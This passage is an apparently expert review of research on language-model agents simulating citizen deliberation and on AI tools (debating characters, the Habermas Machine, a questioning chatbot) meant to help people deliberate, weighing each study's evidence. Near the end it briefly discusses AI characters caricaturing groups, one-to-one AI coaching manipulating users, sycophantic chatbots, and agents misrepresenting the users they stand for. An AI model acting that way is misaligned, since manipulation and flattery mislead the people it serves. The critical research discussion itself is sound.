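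A speaker may leave a fact out of the last round because it came up earlier, not because it was forgotten. A synthesis step that uses only the final messages would still lose that fact.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed 100 human discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle about how to test a rule, with language-model agents that each started from one participant's initial answer. About a fifth of the people never posted, while the agents almost always did. Even after Shao matched the groups for participation, the agents reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people did, and their agreement was unrelated to whether their answer was correct. Because the puzzle has a right answer, the result is weak evidence about disputes over values.

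These results are consistent with each other if agents tend to move back towards their model's default view. Flechtner's agents already held that view, while the others started from different positions and converged. Wan and colleagues found that the groups' final positions stayed close to the underlying model's default.

### Giving each agent a real participant's outlook

The obvious remedy is to give the agents different outlooks. Flechtner tried this in a pilot with 60 discussions, three topics and two models, first sorting participants in real assemblies into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations. A model then described each cluster's outlook in six to eight sentences, and each of the five agents received one description.

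| Measure | Agents with assigned outlooks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity before discussion | 27.7 | 18.8 |
| Change in agreement on considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Change in agreement on preferences | −0.008 | +0.104 |
| Change in the Deliberative Reason Index | −0.058 | +0.099 |

The agents now differed more than people do, but the index did not rise. Flechtner concludes that the agents revised their considerations to match their preferences, whereas people do the reverse.

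The figures support only part of this. People's agreement on considerations also rose, slightly more than the agents' did. The agents differed in that their agreement on policy did not change. If they had been fitting their considerations to their preferences, the two kinds of agreement should have moved closer together and raised the index.

A simpler explanation for the fixed preferences is that the prompts instructed each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" in both the surveys and the discussion. The descriptions of the viewpoints also included the policies each would support or oppose, so an agent that kept its policy ranking was following its instructions. Citizens' assemblies don't ask their members to keep the views they came with.

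The pilot groups were also more polarised than the assemblies they came from. On energy policy, the five clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, so three of the five agents represented only five of the 29 participants. Each description also focused on the five statements on which its cluster differed most from the average. Assigning roles in proportion to cluster size would make the test fairer, as would descriptions that include the views a cluster shares with everyone else.

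With 60 runs, the result for the index is imprecise. The reported p-value of 0.456 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.21 to 0.09, so the pilot can't rule out a gain almost as large as the one seen in humans. It shows, however, that assigning different outlooks does not guarantee a gain.

### Single models against people

A 2025 study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri, which Flechtner summarises, tested models one at a time. It gave 54 models the surveys from 24 deliberations and compared each model's answers with those of the 526 participants. A model scored well if it differed from the participants to a similar degree on policy and on considerations.

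Models averaged 0.18 and people 0.34, and people scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases. But people consistently beat only 23 of the models, and the other 31 did about as well as people on average. Newer, larger or reasoning-trained models were not reliably better.

The comparison favours people, because they answered after deliberating, while the models had neither deliberated nor read the transcripts. In the 19 forums of Niemeyer and colleagues, deliberation raised the average score by about 0.15, close to the 0.16 gap between models and people here. The cases differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that models may do about as well as people who have not yet deliberated. Comparing the models' answers with those the participants gave before deliberating would test this directly.

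Flechtner treats the two studies as supporting each other. They are not fully independent, because all three researchers have worked at the Centre for Democracy Studies in Aarau, Switzerland, and Veri helped develop the index. The centre had also anticipated in its project description, *Triage against the Machine*, that models might struggle. Replication by a group with no stake in the index would make the findings more convincing.

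### How much the comparison proves

Flechtner's test has three conditions for claiming that a system deliberates: diverse starting views, good discourse and a gain in the index. Failing any one of them rules out the claim, but passing all three wouldn't prove it. The models clearly fail on diversity and probably fail on the index.

A defender of simulated deliberation could object that the comparison was unfair. Each agent spoke only twice, whereas the human forums lasted one to four days, with balanced information and trained facilitators, and many began by building trust within the group. The second survey also showed the agents their earlier answers, which may have made them less likely to change those answers. Flechtner set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero. The five repeats of each set-up may therefore have differed in little besides the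 speaking order, and the 1,980 runs provide much less evidence than 1,980 independent runs would. The models all date from 2025, and Flechtner did not test fine-tuning, retrieval of outside information or discussions that include people.

Although the discussions were short, the groups still earned near-human discourse scores, so anyone judging them by their transcripts would have concluded that they were deliberating well. A longer or better-designed discussion might produce the missing gains, and anyone who wants to rely on one can run the surveys to check. Until surveys show those gains, the quality of the conversation is no reason to trust the result.

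Human groups are harder to defend as the standard for every use, but they are the right standard when agents stand in for people. *HABERMOLT*, for example, concerns AI agents that deliberate on behalf of their users. If the users would have changed their minds after hearing one another but their agents keep the original positions, the agents have misrepresented them, even if the outcome is sensible.

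A group of models might begin with a coherent view of how the considerations bear on each policy, and would then have little to gain from discussion. Flechtner grants that models may already share the kind of understanding that people have to build, but objects that they got it without reconciling any real differences. This objection matters for a decision that has to be legitimate in the eyes of those it affects, but less for advice, such as when a doctor wants to know what the arguments are.

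Flechtner therefore accepts using models to summarise information or prompt people to think of neglected considerations, but objects to treating their conclusions as the result of deliberation. Five agents can help the hospital committee prepare for its meeting on near misses, provided somebody checks whether their arguments include the case for silence. The hospital still has to ask parents to find out what they would think after discussing the matter.

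## Effects on the people who read or take part

A parent who reads five perspectives on the penicillin error may change their mind, understand the other side better, or do neither. Scores for coverage or discourse quality can't show which, because they describe only the text. The main experiments with people tested three very different tools: a display of debating characters, a mediator that drafts statements for a group, and a chatbot that asks questions before a discussion.

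### Reading a debate between characters

People often look for information that supports what they already believe, and AI may make this worse. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) found that people who used conversational AI search made more one-sided queries than people who used ordinary web search. A debate between characters might help by showing opposing arguments that the user didn't ask for.

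*Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 40 participants, mostly college students. Each explored eight questions, such as whether abortion should be legal and whether schools should ban TikTok. For four questions, GPT-4 proposed characters with different professions, which the participant could edit or replace, and each character gave one argument per round. For the other four, participants used ArgumentSearch, a search engine that shows excerpts from web articles for and against a proposal side by side. An eye-tracker recorded what they read, but one participant's recording was unusable, which left 39.

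The researchers calculated the share of attention that went to opposing views as

(*F*ₒ/*N*ₒ) / (*F*ₒ/*N*ₒ + *F*ₐ/*N*ₐ),

where *F*ₒ is the time spent on arguments against the participant's own position, *N*ₒ is the number of characters who made them, and *F*ₐ and *N*ₐ are the same for arguments in agreement. They also calculated it with the number of times the eyes came to rest on the text.

The belief-change score was the number of steps a person moved away from their original position on a five-point scale, multiplied by their average confidence before and after. Someone who moved one step, from "very supportive" to "somewhat supportive", and whose confidence fell from 4 to 3, would score 3.5.

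| Average | Search engine | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to opposing views, by reading time (%) | 54.5 | 52.4 |
| Attention to opposing views, by number of eye fixations (%) | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| Belief change score | 0.47 | 0.40 |

All three differences could be due to chance. The reported test implies a 95% interval for the debate's effect on attention from about six points lower to two points higher, so a large benefit is unlikely. Beliefs barely changed with either system. The average changes were equivalent to one step like the one above for every seven to nine questions.

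The attention measure also makes reading in the debate system look more balanced than it was. Someone who spends a minute on each of four agreeing characters and two opposing ones scores 50%, although two-thirds of their reading time went to arguments they agreed with. The researchers also excluded trials in which participants saw only one side, which happened when they picked only characters from that side. On average, participants picked 0.91 fewer opposing characters than agreeing ones. If users choose the characters, they can easily recreate the one-sided reading the system was meant to prevent.

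Participants who picked a larger share of opposing characters changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38). This doesn't show that the characters persuaded them, because people who are open to changing their minds may be more likely to pick opposing characters.

### The reported buffering effect

Shi and colleagues also used a questionnaire to sort people into three levels of tendency towards bias, and they report that the debate had a "buffering effect" on those with a strong tendency. People with a stronger tendency paid less attention to opposing views when they used the search engine, but this pattern disappeared with the debate. The evidence for a difference between the systems is weak, with p-values of 0.085 for reading time and 0.150 for fixations.

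The published coefficients also suggest a less encouraging explanation. Numbering the levels from 1 to 3 reproduces the study's averages and gives these predictions for the share of reading time spent on opposing views:

| Tendency towards bias | Search engine (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Medium | 54.3 | 52.3 |
| High | 51.0 | 52.3 |

The most biased participants gained about one point, while the least biased lost about five. So the gap between them closed mostly because the least biased participants paid less attention to opposing views in the debate.

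The interviews suggest some reasons for the weak results. Participants found the debates easier to read than academic articles, but vague, and repetitive after the first round. One participant did change position on animal testing after reading that other technologies could produce similar data. The characters also cited no retrieved sources, because retrieving them had made the system too slow in a pilot study. The experiment therefore compared a debate without sources to a search engine with them, and a debate with good sources might do better.

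In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between models than after advice from a single model. However, most of the questions in the eye-tracking study have no answer key.

### The Habermas Machine, step by step

The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, works with the participants' own opinions instead of invented characters. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) introduced it, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain the procedure:

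1. Each member of a small group privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a number of candidate group statements, for example 32, that try to express common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on that member's written opinion.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election and shows the group one or more of the top statements.
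5. The members rank these statements themselves and write critiques of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements. The members rank these too, and then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. According to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which describes data from these sessions, members saw four candidates at a time and rated each for agreement and quality on seven-point scales. They never spoke to one another directly.

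The program can count the votes with the Schulze method, in which a statement wins if it beats each of the others one-to-one. In this invented example, five people rank three statements about near misses.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Tell every family | Tell families who can use the information | Tell families only about errors that did harm |
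| Two | Tell families only about errors that did harm | Tell families who can use the information | Tell every family |
| One | Tell families who can use the information | Tell every family | Tell families only about errors that did harm |

The option of telling families who can use the information beats each alternative three votes to two, although only one person ranked it first. The method is good at finding statements most people can accept, which is the system's purpose.

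### What the mediation experiments found

The experiments had 5,734 participants. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases. They also rated the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. The lead is modest, and the mediators were people playing that role, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat experienced professionals. The system has a larger advantage in speed, since it writes a statement in seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes.

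Groups were less divided after AI mediation, but not after members simply shared their opinions. The result held in a sample chosen to match the UK population.

The system's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, and the revised statements gave minorities more than a proportional share. Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to people's support for the statements.

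### Does agreement show that people reasoned together?

In August 2026, Flechtner objected that members of a group can rank a statement highly without having reasoned together. They may have weighed one another's views, or the model may have found wording that everyone could accept. Flechtner considers the result open to both explanations, but not wrong.

The reduced division is a partial answer, because it shows that people changed their positions and didn't just receive a more agreeable summary. It doesn't show why they changed them. A member might have found a good reason in the statement or gone along with what looked like the group's opinion.

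Flechtner suggests using a measure like the Deliberative Reason Index to tell these apart. Agreement on a policy raises the index only as far as people also agree on the considerations behind it.

Flechtner also doubts a system that relies on predicting people's rankings, since models have trouble giving coherent rankings of their own on value questions. This point is weaker, because the prediction model was trained on real people's rankings and the participants voted on the resulting statements, so poor predictions would have led to low support.

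The Habermas Machine's developers do not seem to have replied directly to the objection. Their January 2026 paper, written before the objection, accepts part of it. The original design deliberately set aside the quality of deliberation and gave priority to combining opinions fairly. Tessler and colleagues also define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they do not deeply believe it. By this definition, a statement that everyone can accept is a success even if nobody's reasoning changed, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that the group had deliberated.

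Without direct contact, people may be more honest because nobody else can judge them, and participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But they also had little chance to build trust or empathy. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the findings as statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

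Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews this work, including Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason and speak for themselves. The paper's main practical conclusion is that participants must be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. Members can use their critiques to contest the wording of a statement, but not the system's predictions about them. Tessler and colleagues propose letting members see and correct these predictions.

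### A chatbot that asks questions

A chatbot can also help people prepare for a discussion without supplying any opinions. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this in a randomised trial with 1,173 people in the United States. Each participant read a neutral summary of one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by police.

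They then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their view, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone who disagreed might reason. The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral and not to press anyone to change their mind. Others answered similar questions in writing, alone. The control group watched an unrelated video. Afterwards, participants discussed the policy by text in 391 groups of three, each made up of people who had done the same activity.

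A model judge scored the messages with a version of the Discourse Quality Index. The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups, so about 62% of them scored above the median control group. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had written alone. Writing alone had no detectable effect on the discussion, so the exchange with the chatbot seems to matter.

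The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the lead over the control groups was 0.38. Li and colleagues found no difference among groups whose members started on the same side. But there were only 88 such groups, about 29 per condition, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of the same size.

Low-scoring messages only stated a position, such as "I'm against it". In a high-scoring message, a participant accepted that facial recognition has advantages but argued that police could get those advantages from searches with warrants, without scanning everyone in public.

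The same model, Gemma 4 31B, ran the chatbot and judged the messages, so the scores may favour a style of argument that the chatbot encourages. The researchers checked the scores against another model and against human coding of 108 messages, and found good agreement. This makes a large error unlikely, but 108 messages are too few to rule out a slight bias towards one condition. As with groups of models, a high discourse score doesn't prove that anyone weighed the arguments.

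### Opinions that change earlier, but not more

The chatbot affected when people changed their opinions more than how much they changed them.

| Measure | Chatbot | Writing alone | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion (%) | 30.1 | 23.0 | 17.4 |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion (%) | 13.8 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Average change over the whole session (points on a seven-point scale) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

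The control groups caught up during the discussion, perhaps because talking to other people prompted the same reconsideration. Li and colleagues take the equal total change as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people. The direction of change also did not differ between conditions, which is stronger evidence, since a chatbot could push people in one direction without increasing the average size of the change.

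Before the discussion, chatbot users reported slightly more empathy for people who disagreed with them (by 0.15 standard deviations) and a better understanding of those people's reasons (by 0.17) than participants who had written alone. After the discussion, the three conditions were similar on most measures, but chatbot users still reported more empathy than participants who had written alone.

Writing alone left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did, possibly because they used the time to rehearse arguments for what they already believed.

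Opinions within groups moved closer together in every condition. The distance between the most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing alone and 0.37 after the video. The researchers suggest that the chatbot prepared people to build a deeper consensus, but they tested only whether each decrease differed from zero and did not test the differences between conditions.

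*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier trial in which an AI assistant suggested messages to one person in a divisive political chat. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed their policy positions.

These results suggest that a tool can help people discuss a disagreement even if it doesn't persuade anyone. They don't show that asking questions works better than displaying several perspectives, because no trial compared the two with the same people and outcomes. For the hospital, such a trial could give some parents a chatbot that asks why another family might prefer not to know about a near miss, and others a written answer with that family's reasons.

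### Interfaces with several characters

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* argues for showing users several characters at once. When a chatbot gives one polished, confident answer, users have little reason to compare views or look for gaps. Several characters might prompt them to do so again. But the paper notes that researchers mostly evaluate this kind of AI with automated scores or expert labels and seldom study the people who use it.

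ArgsBase, a system released in March 2026, includes the user in the discussion. Two models argue about a topic, a third moderates and makes sure the user contributes at least once every three turns, and a fourth keeps a running list of agreements, open questions and arguments. Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2026) report in *ARGSBASE* that all 12 participants in a study agreed that the system helped them consider multiple perspectives. The study had no comparison group and relied on self-reports. Such ratings can mislead, since people tend to trust and prefer chatbots that agree with them too much.

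In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose CONSIDER, a simpler design that presents the user with a single opposing opinion. It aims to help people understand their own values, following John Stuart Mill's argument that even a mistaken opponent can help people understand their own position better. This goal suits disputes with no reasonable middle ground, where moving everyone towards the centre would not be an improvement.

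### Caricature, false authority and manipulation

Characters can misrepresent the people they stand for. Shi and colleagues tried to limit stereotypes by giving each character a profession and background but no stated position. They did not test the results for bias, and they think the model's biases very likely affected the experiment. Users can rewrite a character that seems wrong, but they may replace the model's stereotype with their own.

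Readers may also have trouble noticing a caricature. One participant liked that a cosmetics representative contradicted itself about animal testing, because "that's what they would actually say". A character can seem realistic because it matches what the reader already thinks of such people, and a stereotype would seem realistic for the same reason.

Characters can also give arguments the authority of people who never made them. Some participants chose teachers, students or small business owners because they wanted to hear from people affected by a policy, but no teacher or business owner had written the arguments. In the penicillin case, a hospital committee might give an argument more weight if it came from a character introduced as the mother of an allergic child, although no such mother exists. It would be more honest to label the text as an argument that some parents might make.

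A debate can also make a fringe claim look respectable. Shi and colleagues warn against assigning a character to dispute well-established science, such as the existence of climate change. They suggest marking how reliable each statement is or filtering out those without enough support. These measures would help little with disputes about values, where people can accept the same evidence and still disagree.

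Manipulation is a particular risk in private conversations. Tessler and colleagues note that one-to-one coaching can build rapport, which also makes it easier to influence someone unfairly. A change of opinion alone does not show whether this happened. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues give the example of a person who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration after talking to an AI. The person may have reconsidered, or may have been tired or deferred to a system that seemed to know more. Asking people to explain their new position and answer an objection to it would help distinguish these explanations.

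Participants can manipulate a system too. The Habermas Machine relies on people writing what they really think, and someone who learns how it responds might exaggerate their opinion to move the group's statement closer to their own view.

### Lasting effects

These three main experiments measured people only during or soon after a single session. The eye-tracking study took under two hours per person, the self-reflection trial about 30 minutes, and the Habermas Machine about 15 minutes per question. The results can't show whether anyone still held a new opinion or was more willing to listen to an opponent a month later. In the self-reflection trial, most differences in attitude had disappeared by the end of the session.

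Lasting effects are possible. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But the AI in that study used evidence to argue against those beliefs, which is a different task from helping people weigh reasonable views.

Repeated use could make the effects stronger or weaker. People might learn to ask themselves the chatbot's questions, or they might stop thinking about opposing views until a tool supplies them. They might also get better at choosing characters who agree with them. To test this, researchers would need to let people use a tool for several weeks, then take it away and give them a new dispute to discuss.

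People also have more at stake in real decisions. A parent whose child nearly received the wrong drug may not react like a paid volunteer discussing facial recognition, and people with something to lose have more reason to argue strategically. In the self-reflection trial, everyone in a group had also prepared the same way, whereas at a public meeting perhaps only a few people would. Li and colleagues suggest testing mixed groups to see whether a few well-prepared members improve the discussion for everyone else.
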